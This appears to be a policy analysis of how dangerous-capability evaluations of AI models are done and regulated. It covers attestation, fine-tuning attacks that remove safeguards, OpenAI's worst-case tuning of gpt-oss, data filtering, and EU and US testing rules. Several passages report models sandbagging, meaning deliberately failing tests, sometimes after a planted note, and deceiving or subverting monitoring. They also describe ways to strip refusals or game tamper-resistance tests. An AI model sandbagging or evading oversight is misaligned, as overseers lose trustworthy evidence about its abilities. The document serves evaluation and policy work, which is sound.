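| Dated version name | Which version the company says it is serving | That the system behind the name is unchanged |
| Cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file | That two copies of the weights are identical | What instructions, tools or filters someone has added |
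| Attestation by secure hardware | That an answer came from a particular configuration | That the configuration is safe, or that a change to it matters |
| Behavioral fingerprint, based on answers to chosen questions | That the model's behavior has probably changed | That the model is the same, if the company has prepared for the questions |

Attestation is the strongest of these checks for a closed model. The company runs the model in a sealed part of a computer's processor, which records the weights and software and signs each answer. An auditor can then confirm, without seeing the weights, that an answer came from the tested configuration. A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that it used a particular model, without revealing the model.

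Attestation still depends on the company setting up the hardware honestly, and it doesn't protect against a company that controls the whole attestation system. Ristea and Mavroudis say that the infrastructure for attestation at commercial scale doesn't exist yet. A trivial software fix changes the record, just as months of further training would, so a regulator would still need a rule for which changes require a new test. The record also doesn't cover a scaffold that a customer runs on another computer.

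Outsiders can take behavioral fingerprints without the company's help. Ristea and Mavroudis cite a method that distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95 percent accuracy by asking eight questions. Detecting a small change within one version is harder. A company could also train a changed model to answer the expected questions as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the questions and keeping others secret. If only the answers to the secret questions change, the company may have prepared for the public ones. But an update could make a model better at hacking without changing its answers to any of the questions.

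A regulator could reasonably require attestation for the few most dangerous models and use fingerprints to monitor the rest. It could use either method to decide when to ask for a new test, but not as a substitute for that test.

### Fine-tuning and lost safeguards

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless. A company that trained a model on its own documents could weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

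The effect varies by model. *DataShield* (2026) reports that training on the same set of ordinary instructions caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe loss in Qwen 2.5. So a tester can't assume that training on a customer's data will affect one model the way it affected another.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 small open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, some that imitated harmless customization and others that were malicious. The researchers tried many settings for each combination of model and method. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the models complied. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

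Every model, including the five with extra defenses against tampering, had at least one version that scored above 0.74. The requirement to preserve general ability mattered because some attacks made a model compliant but nearly useless. Without that requirement, one model's general score fell from 59 to 18 percent. Smaller experiments on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, showed similar vulnerability.

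A defense may also look better than it is because its designers stopped the attack too early. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defenses to four open-weight models and kept training each defended model on harmful examples at three training speeds, for 72 runs in total. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale. One defense kept harmfulness low on one model, and in some runs the model lost general ability as it became more harmful, but in most cases the defense only delayed the attack. The defender has to choose a defense before release, and the attacker can then study the weights and decide how long to train.

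These experiments mostly measure whether a model will help, not how much it can do. If a tester has already evaluated a version that doesn't refuse, removing the refusals later doesn't invalidate that evaluation. The experiments do much more to weaken a developer's claim that a capable open-weight model is safe because it refuses dangerous requests.

### Testing the worst version in advance

Supporters of testing before release can reply that testers should build the dangerous version themselves, as OpenAI did in 2025 before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, data about the dangerous subject and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could not build a similar model from scratch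 but could train an existing one much further.

The researchers first trained a version that almost never refused harmful requests, without lowering its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. The biology version had a web browser and specialist data. The hacking version practiced on 264 security challenges.

OpenAI compared the results with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

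The training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. No version could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that solving 75 percent of the professional challenges would take about 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but making them on a live network would probably attract attention.

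According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the trained versions did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. OpenAI released the weights.

The study's results are a strong reason to test a modified version. On one set of long biology questions, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, the model scored higher than the human experts. The released model answered most of the other biology questions, but on this set a developer that tested only that version would have missed nearly all of the model's ability.

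Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small and left out some skills, including attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple. Further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out might also have helped. OpenAI had an interest in releasing the model, and it did not publish the trained versions, so outsiders can't examine them.

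In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with malicious fine-tuning before release.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to make the worst version of a model less dangerous by leaving certain facts out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of the models, they removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the main training documents. A more selective filter used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the training.

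The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with earlier defenses did. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either.

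However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they answered well when the researchers included a paper's abstract with each question. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, reduced this problem, but no defense worked when the researchers combined further training with the supplied text. Testers who try one kind of modification at a time may therefore miss the most dangerous combination.

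O'Brien and colleagues themselves doubt that 10,000 steps is enough. The training took 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run more. Good data may be harder to get. The biology documents in the experiment came from a project whose data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and information about real weapons could be even harder to collect. Nobody knows how much data an attacker would need.

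Filtering also has to be thorough. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out the most hazardous material and cut several other biology data sets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on the full versions of the data sets that were halved for gpt-oss, and found no substantial difference in biology.

Later work raises doubts about the experiment itself. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) took the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* and rewrote their weights in a way that left every answer the same but changed how quickly the models learned. They then trained each model on biology questions for 293 steps and tested it on those questions and on new ones.

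| Model | Correct on the training questions | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model eliminated its apparent resistance on the training questions and more than halved the gap on the new ones. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it look about as resistant as the filtered one, although it had learned from all the dangerous documents. A developer could therefore rewrite a model to pass a tamper-resistance test without removing any dangerous documents from its training data.

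Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may offer little or no protection against tampering. That may be too strong, because the rewritten filtered model still did 6 points worse on new questions than the unfiltered model. They also ran each experiment only three times, with a much shorter attack than the original study's. But their more general mathematical argument shows that measuring how much information a model contains at release can't guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn what is missing.

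*DETER* (2026) tests filtering on medical text. In its largest experiment, a filtered model needed to train on only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The paper also tests training the model against medical text while it learns everything else. This raised the number to about 2.1 million tokens, roughly 20 times as many, but still only 0.01 percent of the model's original training data. Predicting medical text is a different skill from answering expert questions about weapons, so the result doesn't directly contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it does show that resistance to relearning can look very different under another measure.

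### How long a worst-case result lasts

A worst-case test is reassuring only if the testers' version of the model fell well short of causing harm. Even then, like Redwood Research's human ceiling, it covers only attackers who do no better than the testers, and it goes out of date as training gets cheaper and tools improve.

Suppose the testers spent *T* dollars, an attacker can spend *A*, and the cost of getting the same result from training falls by a factor of *r* each year. The attacker catches up after

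*t* = ln(*T*/*A*) / ln(*r*) years

If the testers spent $1 million and the attacker has $10,000, the attacker needs about four years to catch up if costs fall threefold a year, or two years if they fall tenfold. An attacker who also has $1 million can match the testers immediately.

Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run. Testers therefore have to outdo the most capable group that might share its work, even if they are mainly worried about lone criminals.

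The formula also covers only cheaper versions of the methods testers already tried. A new scaffold can bring out abilities in old weights that testers could not have brought out at release on any budget, and a new search tool can supply facts that the developer filtered from the training data.

The danger from an old model may stop growing once better open models appear, since attackers will prefer those. OpenAI relied partly on a similar argument when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models. But Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases in danger from successive releases could add up to a high level. A regulator who compares each model only with the last one would never find a reason to block a release in such a series.

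A worst-case test is therefore most useful when it covers a stated period, such as two years, and attackers with stated resources. When the period ends, testers can repeat it with current tools. A developer that still controls the model can act on a bad result.

### Closed models and open weights

OpenAI could withdraw the faulty GPT-4o update in four days because it controlled the model. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can take down the official copy of such a model, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

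The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse, limit how much each customer uses, and block accounts. Users of an open-weight model can delete its filters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. If an open-weight model is capable enough to cause serious harm, its developer can't rely on safeguards and has to argue that the danger is tolerable without them.

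With open weights, anyone can use a hash to confirm that they have the exact file that was originally evaluated, even years later and without the developer's cooperation. Outside researchers can also fine-tune the model without asking permission, and fine-tuning is the best method so far for recovering hidden skills. With a closed model, outsiders may have neither the exact version nor the access needed to fine-tune it. A customer who uses an open model through another company's servers loses much of the benefit of open weights, because that company may have changed the model.

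Tse and colleagues would set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models, since a closed model's safeguards can reduce some of the risk. They also recommend releasing the more worrying models in stages. They report that approved security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, more people then got access through the developer's servers, and the developer released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. A staged release lets the developer find problems while it can still fix them, though the developer still can't know what people will do with the weights years later.

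### What post-release changes mean for each view

A drug-style standard fits a closed model fairly well because the developer can keep the configuration fixed, prove this through attestation, and repeat tests after important changes. Open weights can be modified into many different models, so the standard would have to cover the most dangerous one that testers can build. This goes beyond what drug regulators usually do, since they don't usually assess how dangerous a pill might become if a skilled chemist altered it.

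The critics' objection that products change after testing is therefore strongest for open-weight models. They have good evidence that outsiders can remove safeguards, but much less that modest fine-tuning creates dangerous abilities. In OpenAI's study, a large amount of extra training barely improved the model's hacking. But the study covered only one model, from 2025, and newer models may gain more from new tools.

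Regulating the developer's argument is the easiest way to handle both cases. The developer would have to say which changes its result covers, whom it is meant to protect against and when it expires. For open weights, a regulator would know from the expiry date when to reassess the danger and warn others, but could not recall the model.

Researchers could measure how quickly worst-case results go out of date by retesting gpt-oss. OpenAI has published the attacker it imagined and the scores its trained versions reached. A new team could take the same weights, use current tools and a smaller budget, and see whether it beats those scores. Repeating this every year for several models would replace the guesses in the formula with measurements.

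For closed models, testers could rerun the same dangerous tasks after every update for a year, including updates the developer considers minor, and use attestation to confirm which configuration they were testing. If the minor updates almost never changed the scores by more than chance would, a regulator could safely let developers make them without a new evaluation.

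## How current laws and bills define adequate testing

In 1970 the FDA listed the features of an adequate drug trial. No government has written an equally complete list for tests of dangerous AI abilities, though the European Union has come fairly close. American laws and bills mostly require developers to evaluate their models and leave someone else to decide what a good evaluation is. They are often even vaguer about which changes to a model require a new evaluation.

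Lawmakers can define an adequate evaluation in four ways, and many texts combine two or more.

| Kind of definition | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | The rule names the test and the passing score | China's standard for generative AI services |
| Fixed design features | The rule lists what every good test must include | The EU's Code of Practice; a 2025 bill in Congress |
| Delegated standard | A regulator or a licensed body decides what is good enough | The FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills |
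| Duty to justify | The developer explains why its tests support its decision | Reports under the EU's Code; in a weaker form, California's law |

China has the clearest example of a fixed test. Under its national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. A company can easily tell whether it has passed, but the test only measures whether a model produces forbidden content and doesn't measure whether it could take over a network.

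A bill from September 2025, which Congress has not passed, relies more on how the tests are designed. The entry for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes a program of standardized and classified testing at the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department's attacks on a model would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks that experts anticipate. The department would also arrange "blind model evaluations" where feasible. "Blind" could mean hiding the model's identity from the testers or hiding the test from the model, but only hiding the test would address sandbagging. Developers that refused to take part would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

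### Europe's state-of-the-art rule

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The provider, normally the model's developer, must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It must also conduct and document adversarial testing, or red teaming.

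The phrase "state of the art" lets the standard rise without an amendment. A developer that tested a 2026 model with 2024 methods would probably fall short. But the standard is set by what other tests can do, not by what safety requires. A developer that uses the best available methods complies even if those methods miss some sandbagging models.

Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice until a harmonised European standard replaces it. Developers that follow neither the code nor a standard must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying. Similarly, a drug company can ask the FDA to waive a design criterion if it explains what it did instead.

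Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these rules on testing:

- Elicitation must be at least state of the art and must minimise the risk of under-elicitation. The Code mentions changing the computing budget, scaffold and tools, as well as prompting and fine-tuning.
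- Testers must at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could realistically manage, and the conditions in which the developer expects people to use the model.
- Testers must minimise the risk that the model deceives them during the evaluation. The Code gives sandbagging as an example.
- Evaluators need enough access, computing power, staff and time. The Code suggests that 20 business days would be enough for most evaluations.
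- Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

These design features are much like the FDA's, and they cover two of the main ways a careful test can mislead. The Code is still less specific than the drug regulation, and it doesn't set a number of attempts or a token budget. Developers may use "model organisms" (models deliberately given a known trait), but they don't have to run one as a positive control.

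The Code also requires the developer to send the EU's AI Office a report, before releasing a model, that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. The report has to describe the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. The margin must allow for under-elicitation and for improvements in the model's abilities after the test.

The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation per task and better evaluation methods. If the developer plans the change itself, it must finish the update before making the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, except for models whose capabilities, tendencies and affordances (such as the tools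 they can use) have not changed since the last report.

The EU AI Act applies the term "substantial modification" to high-risk AI systems used in fields such as hiring and medicine. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. The FDA takes a similar approach to medical devices with preapproved change plans. This approach would not work well for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose.

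### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Code binds the developers that signed it, but a company can further train someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, that company becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, as a rule of thumb if its modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the line is

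10^26 / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 operations.

A fine-tune that used 10^22 operations would be about 3,300 times below the threshold. Yet 10^22 operations is a lot of fine-tuning. By the usual approximation, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so that is enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on about 17 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used only 300 million tokens when they tried to restore the dangerous biology knowledge they had filtered out of their models. On a model with 100 billion weights, that would take roughly 2 × 10^20 operations, or about 1/180,000 of the threshold.

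The difference in cost is about as large. If a processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the fine-tune would cost about $14,000, while reaching the threshold would cost about $46 million. Anyone who can spend that much on modifying a model is probably already an AI company.

If the modifier of a model with systemic risk doesn't know how much computation the original took and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the Act's 10^25 threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A developer that keeps this figure secret can therefore lower the threshold for everyone who modifies its model. In the example above, the threshold would fall tenfold, but the fine-tune would still use less than 1/300 of the computation needed to reach it.

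The Commission set the compute threshold to spare ordinary customers the duties of a frontier developer, and it expected few modifications to meet it at first. The threshold makes sense for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to danger because the amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a weak predictor of its effect. In AISI's auditing game, repeated training on a single worked example recovered a model's hidden skill. A new scaffold or a larger token budget, neither of which involves training, can also let a model complete attacks it previously failed.

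A modifier who stays below the line has no duty under Article 55 to evaluate the model first, but using the modified model to commit a crime is still illegal. The original developer may have to revise its report if it learns that such modifications have undermined its justification, though with open weights it may never find out.

### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes them as oversight laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

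California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds, how it checks whether a model has reached them, and how it uses outside evaluators. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

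SB 53 sets no standard for the assessments themselves. A company must describe its approach but doesn't have to show that the approach is good enough. A company that promises three rounds of fine-tuning and does one has broken the law, but it would be much harder to catch if its framework mentioned only "appropriate testing". The law therefore gives careful lawyers some reason to keep the framework vague, although a vague framework may also attract criticism.

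SB 53 requires developers to publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but it does not define the term. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide which changes are large enough to require a new report.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had stricter testing requirements. Developers would have had to describe in detail how they tested whether someone could make the model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software. They would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Those clauses addressed elicitation and later changes more directly than anything in SB 53. The final law instead largely follows California's approach, and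 creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related" frontier-safety statutes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes signs of an emerging consensus on this approach, in which developers implement and publish safety frameworks. Any consensus is that developers should have a written procedure, and there is much less agreement about what the procedure has to contain.

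### Voluntary review in Washington

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. Developers that dislike how officials define adequate testing can decline to take part, so the definition matters less than it would in a mandatory review.

In practice, developers have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison of three federal bills in the newsletter Transformer, argues that a formal licensing system would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. It also reports that the White House's task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Without an agreed standard, those auditors have to decide what adequate testing means, at least until the government defines it.

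### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The most developed federal text is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which grew out of a wider draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft proposed preempting state laws for three years, one of its most disputed features (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026). It also included a voluntary federal testing program (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the narrower bill with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

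The July text places heavier duties on larger developers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties that affect testing |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report, including risk assessments, with each new or substantially modified model |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
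| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

The annual auditor checks whether the company did what it promised. Only the licensed verifier, an independent verification organization, judges whether those promises were adequate. A developer in the middle tier could therefore pass its audit by following a weak framework, as long as the framework met the government's minimum requirements.

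The bill leaves those requirements to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to, within 180 days of the bill becoming law, issue "minimum requirements for assessments" by the verifiers. The only guidance is that these must take into account "relevant approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". The bill does not mention elicitation, computing budgets or numbers of attempts.

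The verifiers' own plans would probably contain much of the definition of adequate testing. To get a license, an organization must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary may grant the license only after finding every element of the plan adequate. Putting technical detail in these plans is sensible because a plan is easier to revise than a statute. But two verifiers could get licenses with different plans, and the developer chooses which one to hire. A developer that wants an easy assessment would look for the least demanding approved plan.

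The bill does give verifiers a reason to test thoroughly. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might collect fees for years before anyone discovers a failure.

The Under Secretary must also revoke an organization's license if technology makes its methods "obsolete" for verifying that a developer has adequately reduced the risk. This resembles drug law's rule on withdrawing drugs that newer tests call into question, but it applies to the tester instead of the product. If researchers found that a common check for sandbagging missed half of all sandbagging models, a verifier that kept relying on it could lose its license, even if none of the models it had passed had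 caused harm.

The obsolescence rule does not by itself reopen assessments made with the old methods. Verifiers must report at least every six months, so a new assessment would come soon, but a developer that releases a model every two months could release three between reports. Whether a method is obsolete is also a matter of judgment, and the Supreme Court in *Hynson* thought that kind of judgment might call for a hearing. A rule requiring verifiers to repeat their positive controls every six months would be easier to enforce.

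The bill's definition of success poses a harder problem for verifiers. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A capability evaluation can show that a model can attack a network, but nobody has good data on how often attacks would follow. Two competent verifiers could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model passes.

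### What the bill counts as a substantial modification

The July text defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its three examples are letting people fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature.

The examples are well chosen, because letting customers fine-tune a model can remove its safeguards, and a developer can't undo the release of weights. The rest of the definition is close to circular, because a developer would use it to decide whether a change calls for a new assessment, and a change meets the definition if it calls for one.

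The focus on deployment also leaves a gap when a developer replaces one checkpoint with another under the same name. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview did better than the earlier one at AISI's simulated attacks. A swap like that would make the model more dangerous without changing how people used it. A regulator could argue that the newer checkpoint was a "new" model and so needed a report, but the developer could reply that it was only an update. The bill's definition of a frontier model adds to the confusion, because it mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other substantial modification", which suggests that training is itself a substantial modification.

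The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria that settle such questions. For example, the criteria could add a requirement, missing from the statute, for a new assessment after any update that raises a model's score on a short set of hacking tests by more than an agreed amount.

It is also unclear whether someone who fine-tunes another company's model has any duties. The 10^26 threshold counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a hobbyist who downloads a frontier model and briefly fine-tunes it has produced a model above the threshold and must publish a report. Under a narrower and more practical reading, only the hobbyist's own computation counts, so the hobbyist has no duties. Congress probably did not intend to regulate hobbyists, but the narrow reading would also exempt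 a well-equipped group that adds a dangerous skill to a model.

### Stronger bills at the end of 2026

Trahan has since revised the bill. On November 19, Targeted News Service carried an announcement that a new summary was available and the full text would follow. By early December, Hashim and colleagues were comparing the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

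| | FRONTIER (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or verifies | Licensed private organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Licensed private organizations |
| Approval needed before every release? | No | No general license, but Commerce could block a release | Yes |
| Binding federal safety standards? | No | Yes, set by the government | Not stated in Transformer's comparison |

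The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a model goes into wide use. Government staff would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. The earlier test would address Helen Toner's objection that many of the most worrying risks arise inside companies.

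Under the draft, CAISI could also make a company set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. To enforce a limit on capability growth, CAISI would have to measure capabilities consistently from one model to the next. An elicitation gap that changed between models could make growth look faster or slower than it was. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills but note that most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. At the current pace of development, companies would replace their models several times before then.

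The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, is the closest to drug law because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The definition of an adequate evaluation would matter more under this bill than under the other laws and bills, since developers could not sell a model without an adequate evaluation.

In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under current law.

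### A test with too small a budget

Suppose a developer limits its model to 10 million tokens per attempt at a set of hacking tasks, the model fails many of them, and the developer reports the limit honestly. AISI's experiments showed that some of those tasks may need up to 50 million tokens, and an average attempt at that higher limit cost only about $10.

This developer would probably have fallen short of the EU's Code, because it promised to match realistic attackers in its testing and almost any attacker can afford $10. The AI Office could argue this without showing that the model was dangerous.

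The developer probably hasn't violated California's law unless its own framework promised a larger budget. The report is accurate, so it doesn't violate the law's ban on false statements. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a similar ban, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A verifier could still list the small budget as a deficiency and recommend a better test, but only very large developers have to hire a verifier. Whether the verifier objects would depend on the plan in its license and on the minimum requirements, which the Under Secretary has yet to write.

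The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside the company, so an inadequate testing budget would be the government's mistake. This would remove the developer's incentive to run an easy test, but CAISI's staff could still run out of time. Under the MONITOR Act, a weak test could lead to official approval. If customers took that approval as proof of safety, it would be worse than having no approval system.

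### A model that sandbags

The Code is the only one of the main texts that explicitly requires developers to guard against sandbagging during tests. A developer that only prompted its model would struggle to claim that it had minimised this risk, since the evidence from test models favours fine-tuning. But the Code doesn't require developers to eliminate the risk, and a developer could use every recommended method and still fail to detect sandbagging.

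California's law and the July FRONTIER text require a developer to report an incident to the government if a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Both texts exclude deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

If a model deliberately failed a hacking test, the failure might count as a reportable incident, because the testers designed the test to bring out hacking rather than deception. If the model failed only after testers planted a note saying that high scorers would lose their skills, as in Apollo Research's experiments, the exclusion for tests designed to bring out deception would probably apply. This exclusion is reasonable in a reporting rule, because without it testers would have to file a report every time a staged experiment produced deception.

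The larger problem is that a developer can report only what it notices. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A model that sandbags successfully leaves no such facts, and the developer that looks least carefully has the fewest incidents to report. These rules will help people learn about sandbagging that developers have already caught, but they do little to make anyone look for it.

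The July text gives verifiers the "systems" and other information they reasonably need, but doesn't mention permission to fine-tune a model, so a developer could argue that letting verifiers read its test records is enough. The verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, so the public or the government might at least learn that nobody outside the company had tried the best available method.

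### A change after the test

The developer, a customer or a stranger with a copy of the weights can later fine-tune the model. The table shows how the laws and bills would treat this and other changes.

| Change | EU Code and guidelines | California | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer trains the model further | Update the report first, if the change undermines its justification | New report if the developer considers the change substantial | Unclear, unless the result counts as a new model |
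| Developer adds a tool | Same | Same | New report if the tool makes a risk assessment necessary |
| Developer releases the weights | Same | Same | Named as an example of a substantial modification |
| Customer fine-tunes the model with 10^22 operations | Far below the line for the customer; the developer may have to update its report | Probably no duty for the customer | Probably no duty for the customer; the developer may owe a report when it first offers fine-tuning |
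| User builds a better scaffold | No duty for the user; the developer may have to update its report | No specific trigger | No specific trigger; the verifier's next report may cover it |
| Researchers invent a better test | Update if it shows the old assessment to be materially wrong | No specific trigger; yearly review of the framework | Verifiers with obsolete methods lose their licenses |

The Code's trigger covers the most kinds of change because it depends on the developer's reasoning instead of a list of events. A scaffold that makes the old result unreliable counts under the Code, even if the weights haven't changed. But the developer decides whether it has "reasonable grounds" to think its justification has failed, and a developer that wants to release an update quickly may be less likely to find them.

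The FRONTIER Act's examples are easier to check, since anyone can see that a company has released a model's weights. A short list of changes that always require a new assessment, combined with a general duty to reassess for everything else, would probably work better than either approach alone. The FRONTIER Act's fixed reporting dates provide a third safeguard, since they don't depend on anyone admitting that a change was important. The Code's six-month updates are a weaker safeguard, because a developer can skip one by concluding that its model has not changed.

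None of these rules does much to control third parties who modify open-weight models. A developer can assess the risk of such changes before releasing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but most of those who later modify them fall below the rules' thresholds or are too hard to find.

### Critics of the open definition

Many advocates of regulation want the government to fill these gaps. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the research group FAR.AI asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", mandatory audits, and evaluations that are "substantive, transparent, and independent". They are right that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. But "substantive" is no more precise than "adequate", so a bill that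 copied the letter's wording would still leave whoever enforced it to decide what counts as adequate testing.

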